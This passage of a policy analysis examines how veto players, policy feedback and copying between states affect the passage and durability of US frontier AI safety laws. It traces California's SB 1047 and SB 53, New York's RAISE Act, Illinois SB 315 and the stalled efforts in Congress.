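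These findings are consistent with each other if a law is protected by disagreement among the people who hold the vetoes when someone tries to change it, as the spatial model predicts. Divided government at enactment doesn't ensure divided government later. It may even produce a law that neither party much likes, which gives the next party to win full control a motive to rewrite it as well as the votes. The findings give little support to the common claim that a law lasts because it was hard to pass, and fit better with the narrower claim that it lasts while its opponents lack the votes to repeal it.

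Studies of economic policy provide some indirect support for the narrower version. Tsebelis cites research by Robert Franzese, who found that rich countries with many veto players tend to keep their existing budget patterns, such as high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. Countries with single-party governments could change theirs. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Inflation stayed low in rich federal countries and high in developing ones. Deficits and inflation depend on much besides legislation, so these findings don't show that vetoes protect a particular statute.

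### The dangerous first decade

In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), Ragusa reports that the risk of repeal for landmark laws rises for about five congresses, or ten years, and then declines. *Political Learning from Rare Events* offers a reason why government agencies might follow a similar pattern. Ending an agency is costly and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have learned how it performs. An agency's risk of being ended should therefore not simply fall with age, contrary to what the economist Anthony Downs assumed in 1967.

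Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell estimated that a federal programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing form or ending in each of its first ten years, according to Eric Patashnik in an interview with the Niskanen Center. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change or end within a decade. Programmes that last about ten years become steadily safer, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

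UChicago News also applied the research to the Congress elected in 2010, when Republicans took nearly a quarter of the Democrats' House seats. It expected spending cuts to fall on programmes from Barack Obama's first two years, while many from Bill Clinton's presidency were almost impossible to cut. This suggests that a change in party control most endangers programmes the previous majority created recently. If frontier AI laws follow Ragusa's curve, those passed in 2025 and 2026 will be at greatest risk in the mid-2030s.

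### What three young laws can show

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and none has repealed it. Suppose each law has the same chance *p* of being repealed within the period observed, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no repeals is then (1 − *p*)³. A common convention is to rule out any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)³ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − ∛0.05, or about 63%, so the lack of repeals among these three laws does not rule out a repeal rate that high.

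The table gives the same limit for other numbers of laws.

| Laws observed, with no repeals | Highest true repeal share not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even the 63% limit is too optimistic because the three laws are not independent. They are similar, much the same companies object to them, and a single federal preemption statute could displace all three at once. If they are certain to survive or fail together, they count as one law and the limit is 95%. The limit also depends on which laws are included. Adding Colorado's repealed AI act, which covered different uses of AI, gives one repeal among four laws and raises the limit from 63% to 75%.

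The record so far is also what we would expect if these were ordinary programmes with no special protection. If three independent laws each faced a risk of 4% to 5% a year, all three would get through their first year untouched 86% to 88% of the time.

### The laws that never passed

Studying more laws over more years would not solve every problem, because vetoes affect which laws pass. Where there are many veto players, the bills that become law mostly have wide support, and that support, rather than the vetoes, may be why they last.

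An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Two states consider the same 100 bills. Fifty have broad support, and 90% of those would last ten years if enacted. The other 50 have narrow support, and 50% of those would last. The first state has few veto players and passes all 100 bills, of which 70 last ten years. The second has many veto players and passes the 50 broad bills but only 10 of the narrow ones. Of its 60 laws, 50 last ten years.

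The survival rate is 70% in the first state and 83% in the second, only because the extra vetoes blocked 40 bills, half of which would have lasted. No law in the example is safer in the second state than it would have been in the first, so a researcher comparing the two rates might wrongly conclude that veto players protect laws.

This makes Maltzman and Shipan's result harder to dismiss. If divided government filters out bills with narrow support, the laws that pass should look more durable than they really are, yet they still proved less durable. Ragusa and Birkhead's approach reduces this problem by following laws after enactment and relating repeals to later changes in Congress. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a later election may change both the public's view of a law and who holds the vetoes.

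Wide support at enactment can also disappear. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) examine what they consider the three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures passed by Congress. One targeted Prohibition, the nationwide ban on making, transporting and selling alcohol. Prohibition was a constitutional amendment, so it needed two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states, more support than an ordinary law needs. The states ratified it in 1919, but another amendment, which needed the same majorities, repealed it in 1933.

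The other two repeal drives failed, although their targets were ordinary statutes. One targeted a provision of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states pass right-to-work laws, which forbid contracts that require workers to join or pay a union. Democratic platforms called for the repeal of all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980, but the provision is still in force. The other targeted the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, which survived a final repeal attempt in Congress in 2017. Mayhew and Yan write that "a congressional enactment can be just a first draft". They chose these cases because the conflicts were extreme, so the cases don't show how often laws survive. But they show that the largest set of vetoes in American lawmaking did not save one measure once opinion had turned against it.

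### Beneficiaries and sunk investments

Paul Pierson and Eric Patashnik explain durability differently, through what is usually called policy feedback. They argue that a law lasts if it creates beneficiaries who will defend it and leads people to make investments that repeal would waste. According to a similar explanation in UChicago News, older programmes are safer because interest groups and officials have had time to build them up and protect them.

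The Affordable Care Act is the standard example. According to Scheffler (2024), in its first decade it faced more than 2,000 legal challenges, over 70 repeal attempts in Congress, and sabotage by the Trump administration. Many of its central parts remain, and Congress later temporarily increased some of its subsidies. Scheffler writes that the law finally seems to have won enough public support to survive. Prohibition also fits the account, since few lawful businesses depend on a ban.

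Veto players also helped the health law survive. In 2017 the Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency. They tried to repeal the law through a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster and needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but a few Republican senators voted no. The two explanations are compatible here, because those senators could stop repeal in the Senate and had a reason to do so when people stood to lose coverage.

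Even laws that create benefits can be repealed. In 1988 Congress expanded health cover for older Americans through the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, and the next year it repealed the law. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* treats this as a rare exception, because entitlements are among the hardest programmes to repeal. The act charged older people for the new cover, and many who would pay the most objected loudly. A law's survival seems to depend on whether people think they gain from it on balance, and whether they notice the gain in time.

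Pierson's work also casts doubt on whether vetoes reliably protect welfare programmes. As Däubler summarises it, veto points may help opponents block cuts, but they may also make cuts easier by letting several parties share the blame. Däubler notes that the two leading statistical studies of welfare cuts at the time found no clear effect of veto players. Case studies of federal countries, however, found that federalism hampered cuts.

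The fall in repeal risk after the first decade could come from policy feedback, where laws gain defenders as they age, or from selection alone, because the most vulnerable laws tend to be repealed first. Suppose half of all laws face a 10% risk of repeal each year, the other half face 1%, and these risks never change. The average risk in the first year is 5.5%. After ten years, about 35% of the vulnerable laws remain, compared with 90% of the others, so the average risk among the remaining laws is 3.5%.

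Frontier AI laws have few natural beneficiaries. If a published safety framework prevents a catastrophe, nobody knows who would have been harmed, so the people it saved won't lobby to keep the law. But an audit requirement creates business for auditors, who would lose money if the state repealed it. Developers may also become less hostile once they have hired staff and set up reporting systems, since repeal can't recover what they have already spent. Policy feedback would then make audit requirements more durable than disclosure requirements alone, even though audits are harder to pass. Both effects begin only once a duty is in force, so they can't protect it from repeal before then.

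### Whether a stable law must be rigid

If many veto points keep a law in place, they might also keep it from adapting to new technology. In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) dispute that countries have to choose between stability and adaptability. They call a policy adaptable if it responds adequately to economic shocks, and stable if it doesn't change for any other reason. Tsebelis defines policy stability more broadly, as the difficulty of making any large change, including a sensible one.

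A cross-country comparison that held income, region and legal tradition constant found no negative correlation between stability and adaptability. Countries with more veto players weren't less adaptable either. The main example is Chile, whose policies are both more credible than Argentina's and better adjusted to shocks. Comparisons of whole countries are crude evidence, since a country's general record may be a poor guide to how it handles one law. The definitions also make the result less surprising, because a policy that changes only in response to shocks can be both perfectly stable and perfectly adaptable. But the finding is evidence against the view that vetoes inevitably keep policy from changing.

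The explanation is that politicians design policy partly around their chances of having a say later. In a simple example, a single decision-making seat passes at random among three parties with different views. The party in the seat has only a one-in-three chance of holding it next time, so it has good reason to write its policy in a form that its successors can't easily change, even if the policy then can't respond to events. If there are two seats and both holders must agree, each party's chance of having a say next time rises to two in three, and locking the policy in becomes less attractive. Tommasi and colleagues also show that more veto players can make long-term cooperation easier to sustain, because breaking an agreement becomes less tempting.

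Tommasi and colleagues' cooperative result conflicts with Dziuda and Loeper's more pessimistic conclusion about politicians who look ahead. The cooperative result depends on players in a repeated game sustaining cooperation over time, which polarised parties may fail to do.

In AI law, legislators can write details such as a compute threshold into the statute or let an agency revise them. A majority that expects to lose the next election has reason to write them into the statute, while parties that expect to share power for years have more reason to let the agency adjust them.

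## How state bills on frontier AI were vetoed, narrowed and passed

California, New York and Illinois have the same basic veto points, two chambers and a governor, and Democrats held all of them while the frontier AI bills were being considered. California's governor vetoed one strict bill, New York's governor rewrote another, and the governor of Illinois signed one with a duty that the other two states had dropped. If a party that controls every veto point counts as one veto player, strict bills should have passed easily in all three states.

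### California

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, passed both chambers in August 2024 by about three votes to one. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it, and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome.

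Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The Assembly had passed the bill with less than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, and legislators didn't attempt an override.

Newsom also commissioned a report from outside experts, published in June 2025, which favoured transparency, third-party evaluation of models, and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires a published safety framework and protects employees who report dangers, but it imposes no shutdown duty and no duties on computing providers.

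SB 53 also changed on its way through the legislature. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025, then removed it before the final text. They also removed a clause that would have had the attorney general propose new legislation if smaller developers turned out to create catastrophic risks. Other changes broadened the bill. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50 and added the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

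### New York

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it passed both chambers on 12 June. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the votes as 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the bill barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 had set its fines at 10% and then 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training, so the two bills allowed the same fines for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train.

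A New York State Senate draft of 3 June 2025 would also have required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers, but the signed act does neither. These provisions were probably removed before the bill reached the governor, since City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the main things the sponsors lost in negotiations with her and mentions neither.

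New York governors have a bargaining tool that California's lack. They can delay a bill until the end of the year and offer to sign it if legislators agree to change it in the next session through a "chapter amendment". According to MultiState, which follows state legislation, Governor Kathy Hochul does this with roughly one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors. The RAISE Act reached her on 9 December, six months after it passed. Two days later, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had crossed out the whole text and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53.

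Legislators at first refused, then negotiated, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The deal dropped the ban on unsafe releases. It also meant the law would apply to developers based on their revenue instead of their spending on computing power, which leaves out companies that train large models but earn little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

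The sponsors won some things back. Hochul's draft required developers to report a serious incident within 15 days of being certain it had happened, while the final deal requires a report within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, but according to the New York Law Journal (2025), it went no further in substance than California's. Gounardes's claim is fair on reporting and oversight, but neither law includes the June 2025 bill's ban on releasing dangerous models.

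The chapter amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 repeals the December law's whole article and adds a new one under the same number, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Hochul and the legislature had agreed the main terms of the amendment before she signed the December law, so the provisions the act lost were concessions made to get it passed and aren't evidence of how durable it is. A researcher who simply counted repeals would mistakenly record a frontier AI law that lasted 98 days.

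The bill had passed both chambers of the New York legislature with more than the 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members needed to override a veto by Hochul. But legislators who vote for a bill may still be unwilling to defy a governor of their own party six months later, so the votes at passage overstate how easily they can override her.

Hochul's bargaining power also had a limit. In the geometric model, a proposer can push the others down to the point where they barely prefer the offer to having no law. But SB 53 already applied to the same large developers, so a copy of it gave New York's legislators little beyond a second attorney general who could enforce it. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source who said there was little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". Legislators who agreed had little to lose by holding out,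 which may be why they got more than Hochul first offered.

### Illinois

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported different bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which, according to PPC Land (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which, as Fortune (2026) reported, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Both companies then supported SB 315, which became law.

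SB 315 passed quickly once its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the AI text on 11 May 2026 as an amendment to a placeholder bill that had been idle for a year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, complaining that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar.

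Legislators made concessions even though nobody was threatening a veto. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) traces the amendments to requests from the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules. The amendments moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028, specified who may conduct an audit, and made clear that the law creates no new civil liability.

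The audit requirement survived. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

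The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act, including following its own framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI said that a developer could do everything it promised in its framework, and the auditor could confirm this, while the model remained risky to release.

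Trade groups still objected to the audits. TechNet, which represents technology executives, said auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without any national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. The audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but Kudon expected more companies to cross that line as the industry grows.

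### Provisions lost and regained

The table compares the five versions. The column for New York's original bill includes two provisions from the draft of 3 June 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE before the governor's changes (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
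| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Liability to the state | For breaches that cause harm or an imminent threat | For failing to publish, report or follow own framework | For unsafe release, weak safeguards or other breaches | For failing to publish, report or follow own framework | As in New York's amended act, and for skipping the audit |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | Yearly in the 3 June draft | No | Yearly from 2028 |
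| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | In the 3 June draft | No | Yes |

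The provisions that came back let the state find out what developers are doing, and do so sooner, but the provisions that would have let it stop a release or punish a company in proportion to the size of its model did not come back. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could pay the largest fine for a first violation in any of the three laws with about an hour's revenue ($10 billion divided by the 8,760 hours in a year is $1.14 million). The fines may still matter because a lawsuit by a state attorney general is embarrassing and expensive, but they are too small by themselves to change a decision about a major model.

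### Whether vetoes did the narrowing

New York provides the best evidence that a governor's veto power narrows bills. The legislature had approved one text by large majorities, and six months later the same legislators accepted a weaker one because they needed Hochul's signature. Little else had changed in those months apart from the passage of SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's explanation that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That might justify clearer definitions, but it doesn't explain the 90% cut in fines.

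California is harder to interpret, because a year passed between the veto and SB 53, and the expert report appeared in the meantime. The report may well have changed minds, but it explains what SB 53 includes better than what it leaves out. The experts favoured third-party evaluation, and legislators added it a month after the report appeared but later removed it, which new evidence doesn't explain. The report was also connected to the veto, since Newsom commissioned it when he blocked SB 1047.

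Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 fits poorly with the later law, SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 regulated only the largest models, but SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with high revenue. If size had been his main objection, he should have liked SB 53 even less. He more likely objected to how much SB 1047 required. Ganghof raised this problem of inferring preferences, and here even the veto player's written explanation is a poor guide.

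Lobbying mattered in both states. The American Prospect reported that OpenAI and other large technology companies helped weaken California's SB 53. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors said that opponents had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken it. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

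But the lobbying and veto explanations are compatible. The lobbyists had failed to stop the bill in the legislature, but the governor could still block it, much as the Swiss doctors in Immergut's study could turn to a referendum. Lobbying also can't explain everything Hochul did. Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, according to Transformer's sources, but her draft did not reflect those preferences. She seems to have wanted to match California's law for its own sake.

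Illinois had the same kinds of veto points but enacted the audit requirement that the other two had dropped. One reason is that the governor wanted the bill. Another is that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it with the audits included, which left trade groups as the opposition. The evidence about risk had also changed. In April 2026, a month before Edly-Allen filed her text, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos when Pritzker signed the bill. All three factors favored the audits, so one case can't show which of them kept the requirement in the bill. Illinois does show that a governor's veto power alone doesn't determine how strict a law will be.

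In all three states, sponsors also dropped provisions before the bill reached the governor: the evaluators in SB 53, probably the audits in the RAISE Act, and an earlier start date in Illinois. They may have been anticipating a veto, as Däubler thinks European cabinets do, or they may have needed votes in their own chamber. The most extreme example is the shutdown duty, which CSIS found in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Sponsors could have included it and let a governor object, but by then they may have thought it was bad policy.

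### Starting again in another state

Six months after the veto of California's SB 1047, Gounardes and Bores introduced a similar bill in New York. In a country with a single legislature, the veto would have ended the matter for a while. A federal system adds veto points for anyone who wants a national law, but it also adds places where a bill can start. Suppose five states each have an independent 30% chance of passing a frontier AI law in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The true figure would be lower because the same companies lobby in every capital, and a bad year for such bills in one state is probably a bad year in the others.

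One or two large states may be enough to set rules for the whole country, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population and 40% of its AI market, according to Dougherty. Where the duties differ, a developer active in all three has to meet the strictest. On the 0-to-10 scale from the earlier example, suppose the governors of three states will sign nothing above 3, 4 and 6. Developers then have to meet a 6, and a veto in either of the first two states doesn't lower that.

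New York's experience complicates this, because California's law also gave Hochul a weaker text to copy. Insiders told Transformer that an outright veto had become unlikely, especially after SB 53 passed, but they worried that she would dilute the bill. SB 53 probably raised the chance that New York would get a law but lowered the chance that it would be strict. Bores complained that some in the industry were treating SB 53 as a ceiling. Kudon made a similar argument in Illinois, saying the audits broke with the principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year.

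Companies that want lenient rules can also look for a receptive state legislature, as safety advocates do. OpenAI's liability shield, for example, was a state bill. But these companies gain less than advocates do from winning in one state, because a lenient law in Illinois doesn't exempt a company from a strict one in New York. Opponents who want to escape every state law at once have to ask Congress to override them.

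### What copying does to durability

Copying protects the provisions that states share, because repeal in one state saves a developer little while the others keep the same duty. Provisions found in only one state, such as the Illinois audit, which costs money, and New York's rule-making office, lack this protection. Companies that want relief have the most to gain by opposing these provisions, and they can say they are trying to make the three laws match. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed Hochul's version for that reason, calling its alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

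The states' laws may gradually converge on the requirements they all share, but those shared requirements could also grow. If California and New York adopted audits, Illinois's audit duty would become as hard to escape as the requirement to publish frameworks. Michigan's HB 4668 contains a third-party audit duty, but CSIS thinks legislators might remove or soften it, as legislators did in California and New York.

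Laws copied from one another also share mistakes. All three use the same measure of computing power and the same revenue threshold, so a developer that reached dangerous capabilities with less computing power would escape all of them. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that the requirements might lead to stronger rules, or might "get locked in as the long-term norm". Under the geometric model, a governor in each state who is satisfied with the current law is enough to produce the second outcome.

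Illinois and New York have also prepared for federal rules. New York's new office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent to the state's or stricter. Illinois lets a developer satisfy the whole act through designated federal rules, but only if those rules include equivalent audits as well as incident reports. These clauses let companies avoid duplicate work without a repeal. They also make it harder to argue that state laws must be repealed because a federal rule exists, unless the federal rule is weaker.

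### The laws since enactment

SB 53 is the only one of the three whose main duties are in force. They began on schedule in January 2026, and the legislature has neither repealed nor suspended them. No company appears to have been publicly fined under the act in its first eleven months. Companies may be complying, or nobody may be checking closely. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because much of the relevant information stays with officials. They will have the same difficulty in New York and Illinois, which both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The first anonymised summaries there are due in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively.

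New York's duties start on 1 January 2027. The act's strictness is less predictable than that of the other two because of its rule-making office. Morrison Foerster notes that the office may impose additional reporting and publication requirements. It could do so without a vote in the legislature, and a later head of the department could withdraw those additions the same way.

The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports, protects whistleblowers and makes each large developer file its ownership and contact details with the state. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise companies to consider a trial audit before audits become compulsory in 2028. A company that followed this advice would gain a little less from a further delay.

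California took up audits again in 2026 with SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. The Senate passed it 31 to 7 in January. That version would have created a state AI safety commission, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, but the Assembly removed the commission. The Assembly passed the narrower bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate accepted it 37 to 0 the same day. Newsom signed it on 9 September.

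SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to work out, by 1 January 2028, how to recognise "independent verification organisations" with the expertise to assess the risks of AI systems. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit against a developer over harm from an AI system, a completed audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. SB 813 therefore does not change frontier developers' duties under SB 53. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the bill as carrying out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel. SB 813 enacted that recommendation as an option a year after it had failed to become a duty under SB 53.

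The act may matter more in Illinois. TechNet complained there that nobody had set standards for AI auditors, and California will now write some. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the agency can't recognise organisations until it has those criteria. The first Illinois audits may therefore go to firms that no state has vetted. If the system works after that, recognised auditors will have a reason to defend the Illinois requirement.

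## Why Congress has passed neither frontier AI rules nor a ban on state ones

By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). By early December, Congress had enacted none that imposed safety duties on frontier developers and none that overrode the state laws, although the president and leading Republicans had wanted an override for more than a year.

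A federal bill can die at any of these stages, which come roughly in this order.

| Stage | Who can stop a bill there | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair, by never scheduling a markup (the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it) | Attach the text to another bill |
| House floor | The Speaker, by not scheduling a vote, or a majority of members | 218 members can force a vote by signing a petition |
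| Senate, by unanimous consent | Any one senator who objects | Ordinary debate, if the majority leader finds time for it |
| Senate vote to end debate | 41 senators | A budget bill, which needs only a simple majority |
| President | The president, with a veto | Two-thirds of both chambers can override |
| Override vote | 34 senators or 146 representatives | None |

Congressional leaders can stop a bill by not scheduling a vote on it. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

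Two kinds of bill can avoid some of these stages. One is the budget bill, which Congress can pass through reconciliation, the simple-majority procedure that Republicans used against the Affordable Care Act in 2017. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the Senate then needs 60 votes to keep it. A duty to publish a safety framework would probably fail that test because it costs the Treasury almost nothing. A ban on state AI laws has the same problem unless its drafters tie it to federal money.

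The other is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Few members want to vote down the whole bill over one unrelated provision, so party leaders add measures that might never get a vote of their own. A provision added this way can skip separate committee and floor votes. The latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also contains a water resources act and a forestry act. The bill still needs 60 senators to end debate and the president's signature, so its negotiators tend to leave out anything that might endanger either.

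### The AI Safety Board bill

On 29 September 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the request failed because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

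Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". Warner had described the bill as "pared down as possible", but it still lacked what Cruz wanted added.

The same day, President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House that CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety standards. The text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, lists some specific steps, and adds that it may eventually make sense to put them into law. Because it is voluntary, the accord needed no vote in Congress, but it also creates no legal duty, and a company can abandon it without anyone's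 consent.

The accord may also have made a law less likely. Speaker Mike Johnson, who decides what reaches the House floor, praised the companies' statement of principles that afternoon but didn't commit to any legislation. In the spatial model, a voluntary standard moves the status quo slightly towards what a moderate legislator wants, so that legislator has less to gain from a bill. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor of Warner's bill, doubted that companies about to go public would put safety ahead of their share price.

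Warner's AI bill doesn't clearly meet the test of a bill that had majority support and failed because one more veto player refused. Cruz objected to passing it by unanimous consent, which is a shortcut for bills that no senator opposes. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The AI bill didn't yet have a number, no committee had examined it, and no vote had shown whether a majority supported it.

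Even if Cruz had consented, the bill would have gone to a House whose Speaker wasn't promising a vote, and then to a president who opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, removing one veto player changes nothing when the others would also say no.

Cruz probably had more influence as a committee chair. He had been working on another bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Reuters, as cited by Stan, the bill would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Cruz cancelled a markup planned for before the August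 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called this the bill most likely to produce action that year, but the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, including over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. By the morning of Warner's request the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election. These talks are better evidence of a veto blocking a law, because a Republican chair and a senior Democrat both wanted one on catastrophic risk but each could stop the other's version.

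### Two failed attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws had already faced the same stages. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans rewrote this moratorium as a condition on new federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule. Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried that a moratorium would block state laws protecting children and musicians. She withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

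The 99–1 margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. A provision that 99 senators truly opposed would fail under any system, so the final vote alone isn't evidence that veto points protect state laws. The bargaining before the vote is more useful evidence. Republicans had 53 senators, so four of them could remove the moratorium by voting with the 47 Democrats. Three Republicans opposed the whole budget bill, which passed only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie, so losing one more Republican over AI would have defeated it.

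The moratorium failed in the second chamber, the Senate. The 60-vote threshold played no direct part, since the budget procedure had removed it. If the House alone made federal law, the moratorium would have taken effect, though this is a little uncertain because the House passed the bill by only one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

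The Senate's vote in July 2025 left states free to pass frontier AI laws. None of the three now in force existed yet, so the vote didn't save an enacted safety law from preemption. A veto in Congress that blocks preemption makes state safety law both easier to pass and more durable, so the usual trade-off between the two disappears when the veto and the law are at different levels of government.

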